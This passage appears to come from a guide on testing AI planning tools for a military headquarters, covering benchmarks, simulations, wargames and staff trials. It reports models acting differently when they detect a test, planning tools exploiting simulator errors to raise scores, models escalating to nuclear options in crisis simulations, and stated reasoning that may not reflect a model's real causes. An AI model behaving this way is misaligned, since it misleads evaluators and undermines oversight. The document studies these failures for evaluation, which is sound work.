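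If the analyst checks 60 drafts and finds no invented facts, the true error rate could still be about 5 percent. If one draft in 20 contained an invented fact, the chance of 60 clean drafts in a row would be 0.95^60, or 4.6 percent. By convention, the upper limit reported is the highest error rate that would still give a clean sample at least 5 percent of the time. For 60 drafts, that is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or 4.9 percent. The limit is approximately three divided by the number of drafts, so lowering it to 1 percent would take about 300 clean drafts.

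The calculation assumes that the drafts are independent. If the analyst made ten drafts from each of six scenarios, and the drafts from one scenario tend to be right or wrong together, the effective sample size is closer to six than to 60. With six independent results, the limit is 39 percent. The analyst therefore learns much more from new scenarios than from repeated drafts of old ones.

Analysts who check only what a draft contains will miss what it omits, and omissions are the more common fault. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on writing mission analyses for ten invented crises, each with ten to twelve documents of the kind a staff would receive. Experts had written 1,257 requirements for the analyses, and the best model met 62 percent of them. At least 60 percent of the failures to include required content were plain omissions. In one case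 the documents named seven partner governments, but the model wrote only "willing regional partners".

The models did best on points stated outright in a single document, meeting 58 percent of those requirements. They met 33 percent of the requirements that called for a judgement found in no document. They were particularly weak at identifying the information the commander would need before deciding. An analyst can copy the method on a small scale by having experienced planners list what a sound analysis must contain before anyone sees the module's draft.

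The study had no officers write analyses for comparison, so we don't know whether a human staff would have scored 60 percent or 95 percent. Four trained planners graded a sample of 190 verdicts and split evenly on 26. Another language model did the main grading without seeing the source documents, so it could easily miss an invented detail that no requirement covered. The study is therefore better evidence about omissions than about inventions. Three of its four authors work for Scale AI, which also sells planning tools, although even the best score they report is unflattering to such tools.

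The count should also include refusals. Claude Fable 5.1's safety filter cut off every analysis the model wrote for one of the ten crises and four of five for another. A staff that discovered this during an operation would have to finish the work by hand.

### Broken constraints and planted false reports

A draft can state a rule correctly and break it later. In MA-Bench, the models did best at carrying limits forward from the documents, succeeding 72 percent of the time, but the benchmark does not test whether they can write a plan that obeys those limits.

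The analyst writes orders with limits that are easy to check, such as no artillery within two kilometres of a hospital and no movement before midnight. Some limits should rule out the most obvious plan, because the module could otherwise comply by luck. At least one order should be impossible to carry out within its limits, to test whether the module reports the conflict or drops a limit without reporting it.

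These tests should use conditions similar to those in the intended-use statement. *WARBENCH* (2026), which used 136 tactical scenarios from wars since 1945, reports that the reasoning of open-source models got much worse when the terrain was complex or the forces were very unequal. In *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025) adapted a commercial Palantir platform to draft courses of action for battalions. The platform produced effective plans for some scenarios but also misinterpreted data, gave inconsistent outputs and handled graphics poorly. Both studies concern the tactical level, so they are more useful for choosing test conditions than for estimating error rates for a corps.

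False reports need a separate test because an enemy will supply them. The analyst makes two copies of a set of documents and adds to one a plausible false report that a careful officer would doubt, for example because it is marked as unconfirmed or contradicts a more reliable source. The module then drafts a plan from each copy several times. If the false report changes the plan, the draft should at least include a warning that the change rests on a doubtful source.

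Analysts have good reason to expect failures here. MA-Bench included traps such as unconfirmed reports, and in the part of the analysis that lists known facts, the models made the mistake being tested for 44 percent of the time. All such tests should run on an isolated copy of the system so that a planted report can't reach a real plan.

### Repetition and rewording

Suppose the planning module reads the same order 20 times and recommends the southern crossing in 14 of the runs. That is 70 percent, but 20 runs are a small sample. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of underlying rates that fit the result:

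(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.7, n is 20, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, which gives 0.668 ± 0.187, or about 48 to 85 percent. The module might favour the south heavily or choose it only about half the time. With 140 out of 200 runs, the range would narrow to between 63 and 76 percent.

Runs may split between two crossings because both are almost equally good, so a split isn't necessarily a fault. It is a mistake, though, to show the commander one run as if the module always gave that answer. When the analyst reports the split, the staff can see that the choice is close and examine it more carefully.

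Next the analyst changes things that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the documents, the names of the units or the wording of the request. The module should make the same recommendation about as often as before. The analyst also has to change something that does matter, for example by removing the southern bridge, because a module that recommends the south every time, with or without the bridge, is consistent but useless.

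Much of what researchers know about this instability comes from simulated international crises. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts some of the best-known early work, a 2024 study in which Rivera and colleagues had five language models act as national decision-makers. All five escalated, and most occasionally chose violent or even nuclear actions. Shrivastava and colleagues found in the same period that rewording a crisis, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions. These studies used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, which developers have long since replaced. In 2025, Xu and colleagues reported similar behaviour in 12 newer models and found that better reasoning didn't prevent it.

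*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough successor. It put 151 scenarios to eight models, varied the wording and the country the model advised, and asked each question five times with the options in random order. In the scenarios about escalation, all five answers matched for only 43 percent of the questions. For 24 percent of the questions, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

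Models chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and in about 10 percent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this difference may be sound, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by up to eight percentage points. Consistency did not guarantee restraint, since Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers and also chose to use nuclear weapons most often.

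But "most often" still meant 1.9 percent of answers. Another 2026 study, by Kenneth Payne, seems to show the opposite. The models chose nuclear signalling in 95 percent of simulated crises, according to King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), and used battlefield nuclear weapons in almost all of the 21 games, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). They never chose any of the eight options for backing down.

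Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so a difference in models can't fully explain the difference in results. Payne's models played rival leaders who answered each other's threats over many turns, while Jensen's chose a single piece of advice from a short list. Neither set-up matches a planning module that drafts courses of action for a staff, and the corps can't infer from either percentage how aggressive its own module is.

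The corps can borrow the method. The analyst can swap the labels of the two sides to see whether the module's output becomes bolder. The analyst can also test attack and defence separately, because Jensen and colleagues found that a model's behaviour in one kind of decision often didn't carry over to another. The analyst should run these tests at the tool's own settings. Jensen and colleagues used a setting that allows a good deal of random variation, and a tool with a different setting may be more or less consistent.

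### Scores against officers

A commander may find it more natural to ask whether the tool is as good as an officer. *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* (2025) compared three language models with six officers, from second lieutenants to colonels. All read the same ten battle scenarios, with names, dates and places removed, and explained what would happen and why. The researchers compared the answers with 30 facts about each battle and calculated a score from 0 to 1 that rewards accuracy and completeness.

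The officers scored between 0.85 and 0.89 and the models between 0.81 and 0.87. The fastest model took about a minute per scenario, while the second lieutenants took more than two and a half hours. The officers understood terrain better, while the best model better traced the later consequences of a decision.

The scores are weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers ran each model five times but analysed only the fifth run, because it was the most coherent and complete. Choosing the best-looking run raises a model's score, and a headquarters won't know in advance which run will be best. The researchers also did no significance tests, and with only six officers, a difference of 0.02 means little. Every participant named the right winner every time, so that part of the test couldn't distinguish good judgement from bad.

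The answer key also can't be historically accurate for at least two of the ten "historical" battles, because they never happened. The scenarios came from a wargaming website and include a 1977 battle between NATO and the Warsaw Pact on the North German Plain and a 1969 Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia.

Explaining a battle from a tidy summary is a small part of planning a campaign. The study suggests only that the models of early 2025 could discuss tactics about as knowledgeably as officers could. To find out whether the planning module matches the corps's own planners, an analyst needs to give both the same task, documents and deadline.

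### When the model recognises the test

The researchers removed the names because a model that recognises a famous battle can recall how it ended instead of working it out. As a check, they asked the models to identify each battle, and the models always failed. This is only modest reassurance, because a model may draw on training text about a battle without being able to name it, and in two cases there was no battle to name. Invented scenarios that have never appeared on the internet, like those in MA-Bench, offer better protection.

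They don't solve a second problem, which is that a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Test documents are often unusually neat, and the trap in them may be easy to spot. Suppose the planning module handles doubtful reports carefully in 60 test sets because they look like tests. The 5 percent limit then applies only to documents that look like tests, and the analyst has learned much less about how the module treats real intelligence reports.

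To make tests resemble real work, the analyst can mix test documents into the normal traffic during an exercise, with the usual formats, abbreviations and typing errors, and compare the module's error rate on them with its rate in open tests. If the module does much worse on the disguised documents, the open tests overstated its accuracy. The analyst should also withhold some scenarios from the vendor, who might otherwise tune the tool to them, even unintentionally.

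Many models write out their reasoning, which is worth reading for signs that a model has detected the test or misinterpreted the order. If the text mentions an exercise, or a bridge that doesn't exist, the analyst has evidence of a problem. The absence of such signs is much weaker evidence that the answer is sound, because the model may not write down everything that influenced its answer, and it can produce a plausible justification for a choice that had other causes. In a sample that Jensen and colleagues read by hand, a quarter of the answers advising China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. This shows that the models could draw on information about the policy, but not that the policy determined their answers.

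An analyst can test a stated reason by changing the fact it cites. If the module's stated reason for recommending the southern crossing is that the northern bridge is too weak for tanks, the analyst edits the documents so that the bridge can carry them and runs the order another 20 times. If the module still recommends the southern crossing in about 14 of those runs, the bridge's weakness probably wasn't the main reason.

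## Testing plans against simulations, wargames and past campaigns

A draft plan can have no factual errors, obey every limit in the order and still lead to defeat. The corps can't test it in a real battle first, so the analyst has to test it in a combat simulation, in a wargame against human opponents, or on a past campaign.

### How a simulation scores a plan

Before a combat simulation can run a plan written for officers, a person or the AI planning tool has to translate it into commands the software accepts, which might specify a unit, a destination and a time. The simulation then runs the plan many times, and a scoring rule gives each run a number.

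Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, point out that public evaluations of complete systems for generating courses of action remain limited. COA-GPT, a US Army research tool, is one of the better documented systems. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, tested it in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II, where a force of 16 units had to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. At the start, the tool's language model, GPT-4 Turbo, gave each unit one command to follow to the end, either to move to a point and fight whatever it met or to attack a particular enemy unit.

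A plan earned ten points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed. It lost ten for each friendly unit destroyed and each retreat across a bridge. The researchers generated five plans with each version of COA-GPT and ran each plan ten times. The version that worked from text alone, without human help, outscored earlier programs that had learned by trial and error, one of them over 112,000 simulated battles. Human feedback raised COA-GPT's scores further, and the best version came within 3.4 percent of a human expert's score.

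That last figure needs several qualifications. The feedback included an instruction to split most of the force into two groups and attack the enemy's artillery, so a human supplied part of the plan. The game is also mostly deterministic, so ten runs of one plan give nearly identical results, and the 50 runs provide little more information than five would. COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods, perhaps because those methods could steer their units throughout the battle.

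The score does not fully reflect those losses, because losing ten units while destroying ten earns the same as losing and destroying none. The rule also gives no points for seizing the objective. The enemy posed little challenge, too. Its ground units moved to fixed positions at the crossings and fired at whatever came into range, and its aircraft flew a fixed patrol.

The Army took a later version to a large exercise in California in July 2026. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes it as an experimental platform that could cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but reports nothing about the quality of the plans.

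### What changes when the simulated enemy reacts

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IFPV*, gave the enemy a more active role. In their simulator, bombers and fighters cross a flat map to attack a command centre protected by layers of air defence, and each run lasts at most 20 simulated seconds. Three language-model agents plan the attack. One searches for routes, another estimates the success and losses along each route, and the third writes a timed list of actions. A rule checker sends back any plan that breaks a limit. The attackers then follow the plan exactly, while the defenders use a fine-tuned language model to predict where the attackers will go.

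The researchers report that their framework improved mission success by 19.4 percent over a single language model that wrote the plan in one step. This relative gain corresponds to a rise of 14 percentage points, from 72 to 86 percent, against defenders that had no prediction model. Against defenders that had one, the framework's plans succeeded 61 percent of the time and plans by Gemini 3.1 Pro 49 percent. Before repeating a vendor's percentage, an analyst should ask for the two underlying rates and a description of the opponent.

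Huang and colleagues also ran seven plans against three versions of the defenders. Three of the plans show how much the opponent matters:

| Plan | Success against defenders with no prediction model | With a prediction model trained in the ordinary way | With a model trained to watch bombers most closely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 62% (lowest of seven) | 90% (highest) | 53.3% (joint lowest) |
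| Plan 3 | 84% (highest) | 50% (lowest) | 53.3% (joint lowest) |
| Plan 7 | 78% | 80% | 73.3% (highest) |

A staff that tested only against the simplest defenders would have chosen Plan 3, which did badly against the other two types of defender. Chance may explain part of the change in rankings. The paper gives 100 runs as its standard, but 53.3 percent of 100 is not a whole number, so some of these figures must come from a different number of runs, possibly as few as 15.

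### How a tool exploits a simulator's errors

Plan 1 did best against defenders that were supposed to be cleverer than the simplest ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that decoys misled the defenders' prediction model. If so, a planning tool tuned against those defenders would learn to depend on decoys, because tuning keeps whatever raises the score, even if it only exploits a mistake in the program. The tool's plans would then score well until they were used against an enemy who ignored decoys.

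Large military models contain many such mistakes. Herington, Lane and colleagues (2002), in *Representation of Historical Events in a Military Campaign Simulation Model*, list many in COMAND, a British model of naval and air campaigns. In the version they tested, each side's ships and airbases drew aircraft weapons from a shared stock, so sinking a ship full of missiles left the number of missiles unchanged. Bad weather never grounded aircraft. A tool tuned in that version could learn to leave supply ships unescorted and to schedule attacks in fog. An analyst who knows the model would discount such a plan, but a staff officer who sees only its success rate would have no reason to doubt it.

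Random errors also cause trouble when a tool searches through many plans. Suppose 100 plans would each succeed 55 percent of the time in reality, and the simulator misjudges each one independently, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The highest of the 100 errors is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, so the tool will pick a plan that seems to succeed about 67 or 68 percent of the time, although it is no better than the rest. With only three plans, the chosen plan would seem to succeed about 59 percent of the time. Searching more plans can find better ones, but it also makes the chosen plan's score less trustworthy.

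The analyst can run the winning plan in another simulation the tool has never used. Hillestad, Bennett and Moore (1996), in *Modeling for Campaign Analysis*, recommended developing a set of models instead of one supermodel, and such a set would be useful here. This check works only if the models don't share the same error. The analyst should also watch several of the winning runs with an experienced officer and ask what made the plan succeed. If it succeeded because the enemy never moved its reserve, for example, the analyst has reason to distrust the result.

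### How few models anyone has validated

According to Probasco and colleagues, few tactical or operational models have ever been adequately validated, apart from those based on physical laws. They make this claim in one sentence and base it on a single literature review from 2022, so it is weak evidence about models that armed forces have tested in secret.

Davis and Blumenthal (1991) had already reached a similar view in *The Base of Sand Problem*, a RAND paper, where they wrote that combat models were seldom verified or evaluated well. The Dupuy Institute's *Validation Data Bases Available (Ardennes)* also describes tests against history as very rare, though the institute builds databases for such tests and so has an interest in encouraging them.

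A published validation can also be weaker than it looks. In *Automated Support for Battle Operational–Strategic Decision-Making* (2021), Minguela-Castro, Heradio and Cerrada tested their own model on the German invasion of Crete in 1941. The model builds on Lanchester's equations. Under the best-known form of these, the square law, each army's daily losses are proportional to the number of enemy soldiers. The histories lacked some of the casualty figures, so the researchers filled the gaps by assuming that the square law held. They then fitted a general version of the same equations to the completed table and found an almost perfect match, but the filled-in figures were bound to fit.

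Better data would help, but a RAND dissertation concludes that none of four sources (historical combat, operational testing, other simulations and expert judgement) can adequately describe combat alone. Davis and Blumenthal advised treating combat models more as "mechanisms for exploration" than as sources of answers. For the corps, that means using the simulation to find the conditions under which one plan beats another, rather than to pick the best plan.

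### When more runs don't help

Suppose the corps's planning module simulates the southern crossing (plan A) and the northern crossing (plan B) 1,000 times each. Plan A succeeds in 62 percent of runs and plan B in 55 percent. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 1,000 + 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 1,000) = 0.022

The 95 percent confidence interval is therefore 7 ± 4.3 percentage points, or about 3 to 11. Under the simulation's assumptions, plan A is almost certainly better.

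One assumption is that the enemy's troops at the river receive 300 tonnes of supplies a day. The corps's intelligence officers consider anything from 200 to 500 tonnes plausible. The analyst runs both plans 1,000 times at each of four rates:

| Enemy supplies per day | Plan A succeeds | Plan B succeeds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tonnes | 71% | 59% | A by 12 points |
| 300 tonnes | 62% | 55% | A by 7 points |
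| 400 tonnes | 50% | 52% | Too close to call |
| 500 tonnes | 39% | 48% | B by 9 points |

Plan A crosses opposite the enemy's main artillery, so it does well only when those guns are short of shells. Running each plan 10,000 times at 300 tonnes would narrow the interval to 7 ± 1.4 points, but it wouldn't help the staff choose between the plans, because they are uncertain about the enemy's supplies.

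Averaging the rows doesn't solve the problem, because the corps has no evidence that the four rates are equally likely. If they were, plan A would succeed in 55.5 percent of runs and plan B in 53.5 percent. The average also obscures the fact that plan A's success rate can fall to 39 percent, while plan B's never drops below 48 percent. A commander who could not risk a failed crossing might reasonably prefer plan B.

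### Varying the assumptions systematically

Before seeing any results, the analyst lists the assumptions that could plausibly matter, including those about supply, and asks the relevant specialists for a low, middle and high value for each. Fixing the ranges first prevents anyone from narrowing them later to protect a favourite plan.

Changing one assumption at a time takes few runs but can miss the effects of combinations. Plan A might survive a well-supplied enemy or the loss of a bridge, but not both. Six assumptions with three values each give 729 combinations (3^6), and running both plans 100 times in each combination takes 145,800 runs. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the US Air Force has asked industry for simulations that run up to 10,000 times faster than real time. At that top speed, a 72-hour battle takes about 26 seconds to simulate, and 50 processors could finish all the runs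 in about 21 hours. If the corps's simulation is much slower, the analyst can run a sample of combinations spread evenly across the ranges.

Some assumptions are about choices rather than numbers, such as whether the enemy defends at the riverbank or holds back and counterattacks. The example of the seven air-strike plans shows that such a choice can change how plans rank, so the analyst should include at least two or three different enemy behaviours in the set.

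The report to the commander then states the conditions under which each plan does better. For the corps it might read: "The southern crossing does better if the enemy receives less than about 330 tonnes a day, and the northern crossing does better if it receives more than about 430. Between those figures, we cannot tell which is better. Weather and breakdowns did not change these results." The intelligence staff then also know to estimate how many tonnes the enemy receives each day before the commander decides.

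These tests cover only the possibilities someone thought to include. If every version of the simulation leaves out enemy drones, plan A may rank first in all 729 combinations and still fail in practice.

### What a thinking opponent adds

A wargame can reveal a possibility that nobody put in the simulation. One team plays the corps's plan, and another tries to defeat it. The opposing team is ideally made up of intelligence officers who have studied the enemy, and it knows only what the real enemy's reconnaissance could discover. Umpires decide the result of each clash, and a recorder notes every decision and the reason for it.

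In a wargame, the enemy team might leave the river undefended and shell the only fuel depot behind the crossing, an option the simulated enemy never had. A single game is enough to reveal the weakness, as long as the staff confirms that the real enemy has guns with enough range. The analyst can then add the move to the simulation and run both plans again.

A single game provides very little evidence of how often a plan would succeed. Its result depends on who played, how the umpires ruled and how the dice fell, and all its decisions belong to one chain of events. If the true win rates were 62 percent for plan A and 55 percent for plan B, the analyst would need about 770 games of each, or almost 30 years of play at one game a week, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

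The same difficulty affects wargames that test an AI tool. The NATO Mountain Warfare Centre of Excellence's *Multidomain Operations Wargame Supported by Generative AI* describes a game the centre held in Slovenia in September 2025. On the first day, participants played a historical scenario once without AI and once with a chatbot advising them. On the second day, they did the same with mountain infantry in place of ordinary infantry. The third day added other domains, such as air and cyber. The centre's initial findings suggest that AI significantly improved the outcomes.

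The first two days provide only two comparisons. If the chatbot made no difference and each comparison was equally likely to go either way, both would favour AI one time in four. If the players took the games in the order listed, they also knew the scenario better each time they used the chatbot. The centre adds that models tailored to mountain warfare outperformed general ones, but the games it lists only compared play with and without AI. Planners may have learned from the games how a chatbot could help, but the results can't support a claim about how much it helps.

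### Language models as the enemy

Language models could make it possible to run many more wargames, since experts who can play an enemy are scarce. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game in which ChatGPT 4.0, a much older model than current ones, played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior officers. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard and lasted five turns.

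The model was a coherent opponent. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coastguard ships, protested to the UN, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage of the boarding. These moves split the attachés between those who wanted to keep pressing and those who urged restraint. But Russia specialists found the model too rational. It raised the pressure in small steps, almost regardless of what NATO did, and never made a nuclear threat.

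Wolfe attributes some of this caution to the instructions, which penalised escalation and did not describe how Russia's leader takes risks. The models in Kenneth Payne's simulated crises were far less restrained, so an analyst can't assume that a language model's level of aggression reflects the country it is playing. A cautious, predictable opponent is a particular problem in a test because it makes a fragile plan look safe.

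A language model may also break the rules of the game. In November 2025, NATO's Joint Warfare Centre let AI play a whole wargame by itself. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports that the AI's narrative was strongly coherent but that there were "critical procedural failures". The AI followed the rules significantly better in a later phase, when people played alongside it and staff gave it the rules in a structured format. Before using results from any game that AI has played, the analyst should have a separate program check that every move was legal.

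When one model plays the enemy, 500 legal games are closer to 500 games against the same player than to 500 independent observations of the enemy. The model may never shell the fuel depot in any of them. Besides varying the dice rolls, the analyst can use several models, give them different aims and tolerances for risk, and have human specialists play a few games for comparison.

Losey (2026), in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, reports that Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the US Air Force, wants the AI tools that develop American courses of action to develop the enemy's as well. This would save work, but a move missing from the model's plans for one side may also be missing when it plays the other. Niewood suggested that AI personas of commanders might help represent the fog of war, which he said the Air Force doesn't really know how to incorporate.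 Personas of Chinese commanders will be hard to check because China hasn't recently fought a major war that outsiders could observe.

### Replaying past campaigns

Past campaigns were fought against thinking enemies. The Dupuy Institute's *Military History and Validation of Combat Models* (2017) argues that a combat model cannot be truly validated without tests against modern historical combat. In such a test, the analyst enters the forces, weapons and plans of a real campaign, runs the simulation many times and compares the results with the historical record.

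Herington and colleagues replayed the 1982 Falklands war in COMAND. They ran the campaign 160 times, and the simulated losses of British ships and Argentine aircraft agreed well with the real ones. But they had adjusted some inputs to fit the history. COMAND couldn't represent the bad weather that had limited Argentine flying, so they lengthened the time that aircraft spent on the ground until the number of sorties matched the historical number. They also raised the hit probability of one British missile to make up for guns they had left out. Analysts can't tune a model this way for a future war, because they don't know how many sorties will be flown, so the match is weaker evidence of COMAND's predictive ability than it seems. The replay was still useful because it exposed numerous faults in the code.

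A fairer test separates fitting from prediction. In *Validating A Combat Model (Part IV)*, Lawrence (1997) describes how the Dupuy Institute replayed battalion battles twice. In the first run, both sides had the same combat effectiveness. The team calculated from the result what the effectiveness should have been and used that value in the second run. Only the first run is a prediction, because the second uses information about the outcome. An analyst could instead estimate effectiveness from one set of battles and predict a different set. Even a success would show only that the model suits wars like those in the sample, which may not include any fought with drones.

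To test a planning tool on a past campaign, the analyst loads only the documents that the headquarters had on a chosen date and asks the tool for courses of action. The historical record doesn't show how proposals that the commander didn't try would have turned out. The analyst can get a firmer result by giving the tool the plan that the commander carried out and asking it to predict the enemy's response, the losses and the number of days the operation would take. The analyst can then check these predictions against the record.

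### When the model has read the history

A language model asked where British troops should land in the Falklands can answer "San Carlos" from memory, without comparing the possible beaches. It may also recall the Argentine air attacks that followed and present them as a prediction. Withholding later documents doesn't help, because the model learned about the campaign in training. The Sicily trials had the same weakness, and so will any replay of a well-known battle.

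The analyst can disguise the campaign by changing its names and dates, rotating the map and replacing the weapons with invented ones of similar range. The disguise may fail without anyone noticing, so the analyst should also make a second version in which one decisive fact is different. In a disguised Falklands, for example, the enemy's aircraft might be based too far away to reach the landing beaches. A tool that reasons from the documents should give much less weight to the threat of air attack in that version. If its plan and predictions stay the same, it may be relying on training data about the real campaign.

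Disguise also removes information that planners legitimately use, such as what they know about a particular general. Unpublished cases avoid this problem. The corps can use its own past exercises if their records have never been online or held by the vendor. A very recent operation may also work, but only if it took place after the model's training data ends and the tool has no web access. The analyst has to check both conditions again after every update. Umpires decide much of what happens in exercises, so a tool that predicts the results well may have learned how the corps's umpires think, which is of little use against an enemy.

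## Designing a trial with planning staffs

Officers read the planning module's drafts, keep some parts, rewrite others and present the result to the corps commander as their own work. To learn whether the module improves the final plan, the analyst has to compare plans from staffs that have it with plans from staffs that don't.

### Why the staff and the tool belong in one test

An accurate tool can still worsen its users' performance when it is wrong. Alderson cites a study in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive-care cases. When the AI's predictions were most accurate, the nurses performed 53 to 67 percent better than they did alone. When the predictions were most misleading, they performed 96 to 120 percent worse. The loss was nearly twice the gain, which an analyst could not have predicted from the AI's accuracy alone. A mediocre draft may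 also lead to a better plan by starting an argument.

Staff opinions of a planning tool help a buyer write requirements, but they don't show whether the tool improves planning. For example, NATO ACT, the alliance's command for developing new capabilities, had planners try a web-based tool called Onebrief and reported that the planners were very interested in its steady supply of new features.

### Choosing the comparison group

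A tool's measured benefit depends on what the comparison staffs use instead. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had tested how access to AI changes people's performance. Some had given their comparison groups only internet search, while others had provided human experts or other software.

In the intended-use statement, the alternative to the planning module is for planners to draft three courses of action by hand in 12 hours. That is the right comparison if the corps works that way. If its officers already paste their orders into a general-purpose chatbot, the comparison staffs should have the chatbot too. Otherwise, the module's measured benefit will include gains the corps already gets from the chatbot.

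The module may also come with a better map display than the staff's present one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises giving both groups the same screen, with the AI features switched off for one group. That design shows what the AI contributes, while comparing the whole package with current practice shows whether the corps should adopt it. The analyst can defend either comparison but has to tell the commander which one the trial used.

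Officers in the comparison group might break the rules by using a chatbot on their own phones. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggest restricted laptops, separate buildings or schedules, and an amnesty afterwards for people who admit breaking the rules. The main calculation should still count each staff in its original group, because dropping staffs that broke the rules could leave two groups that differ in more than their access to the tool. A second calculation without those staffs shows how much the cheating affected the result.

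### Assigning staffs to the tool

The analyst should assign the module at random. If staffs volunteer for it, the keenest and perhaps the ablest will get it, and their plans might have been better anyway. The analyst should assign it to whole staffs rather than individual officers, since officers in one room share what they learn. To keep the groups similar, the analyst can pair staffs by experience and skill with AI, then toss a coin to decide which staff in each pair gets the module.

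In a crossover trial, every staff works both ways, on different scenarios. The analyst rotates the order and the scenarios so that neither favours the module:

| Staff | Monday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| A | Scenario 1 with the module | Scenario 2 without it |
| B | Scenario 1 without the module | Scenario 2 with it |
| C | Scenario 2 with the module | Scenario 1 without it |
| D | Scenario 2 without the module | Scenario 1 with it |

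This design compares each staff with itself, so an exceptionally good staff can't skew the result by being assigned to one group. Its weakness is that learning carries over. Staff A may remember on Thursday a question it saw in the module's output on Monday, which improves the plan it writes without the module and makes the module look less useful. Comparing only Monday's plans avoids this problem but discards half the data.

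### Scenarios, training and the time limit

The scenarios have to fit the intended-use statement, and neither the staffs nor the vendor should have seen them before the trial. Performance in one scenario, such as a river crossing, is weak evidence of how the module will perform in a withdrawal or a defence. At least one scenario should resemble cases in which the module performed badly in earlier tests.

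Planning takes a long time, which limits how many scenarios a trial can include. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues estimate that a single written mission analysis takes a planning team a week or more. A trial can save time by giving every staff the same finished mission analysis and starting with the courses of action, but analysts then can't tell whether the module causes mistakes in mission analysis.

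Training affects the result as much as the scenario does. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected a complete novice to gain little from AI, but thought the same novice might succeed six months later. The trial should therefore provide the training that officers will get in service, followed by a practice scenario. The comparison staffs need the same number of hours practising their usual method. Otherwise, extra practice could explain any difference between the groups.

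The analyst must also use the same version of the software throughout the trial. Another interviewee saw a model start refusing requests after an update. The result may soon describe an old version, because new models appear quickly. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted four new frontier models launched during one of its trials.

Finally, the analyst holds either planning time or plan quality constant. If staffs with the module finish in eight hours, and staffs without it take 12 but produce slightly better plans, the analyst can't tell which group did better. Quality matters most for the planning module, so every staff gets 12 hours and then hands in whatever it has. A trial of speed would instead let each staff work until its plan met a set standard.

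### Recording time instead of asking about it

Asking people how much time a tool saved them can give the wrong answer, as a trial in software development showed. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), working for METR, had 16 developers list 246 real tasks and randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. The times they had reported for each task showed that AI increased it by 19 percent.

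The slowdown finding is out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18 percent for developers from the first trial and by 4 percent for new recruits. Both 95 percent intervals include zero (from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower, and from 15 percent faster to 9 percent slower). METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because some developers refused to join so they wouldn't have to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those who joined held back some tasks for the same reason.

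METR (2025) considered the gap between belief and measurement the more robust part of its result. In a May 2026 survey, the median respondent still reported a large gain in speed, of three times (METR, 2026). Such estimates may be more accurate than the 2025 beliefs were, since the tools have improved greatly, but the survey can't confirm this.

A headquarters can avoid some of the follow-up's problems, because the analyst picks the scenarios and officers take part under orders. Officers who resent losing the tool may still put in less effort, so the analyst should check whether the comparison staffs leave more plans unfinished. Developers in the follow-up worked on other tasks while AI agents ran, which made their hours hard to count, so an observer should log what each officer does, including entering data, waiting, and checking drafts.

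The log should give both elapsed hours and person-hours. If four officers take 12 hours by hand and six officers take eight hours with the module, the plan is ready four hours sooner but takes 48 person-hours either way.

### Blind judging and the CADET experiment

An experiment on CADET, a planning aid that the US Army began funding in the 1990s, is a useful template for comparing quality. Kott, Budd and colleagues (2016) describe in *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* how CADET turned a commander's outline of an attack into a timetable of up to 500 actions.

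The researchers found five scenarios of brigade attacks from Army exercises, along with the staffs' handwritten timetables. CADET made its own timetable for each scenario, and a retired officer changed or deleted 2 to 3 percent of the entries. The researchers then prepared every timetable in two styles, which gave 20 packages. One style looked machine-made, and the other looked human, with spelling mistakes and inconsistent abbreviations.

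Nine judges, all ranked major or higher, each graded four randomly assigned packages from different scenarios without knowing how they had been made. The judges scored correctness and completeness separately from 1 to 10, with 5 representing typical Army quality, and compared each plan with current practice.

CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the staffs' plans 4.4, with a standard deviation of about 2. A companion paper, *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016), reports that CADET won two scenarios, lost two and drew one. Kott and colleagues conclude that CADET saved much time without loss of quality.

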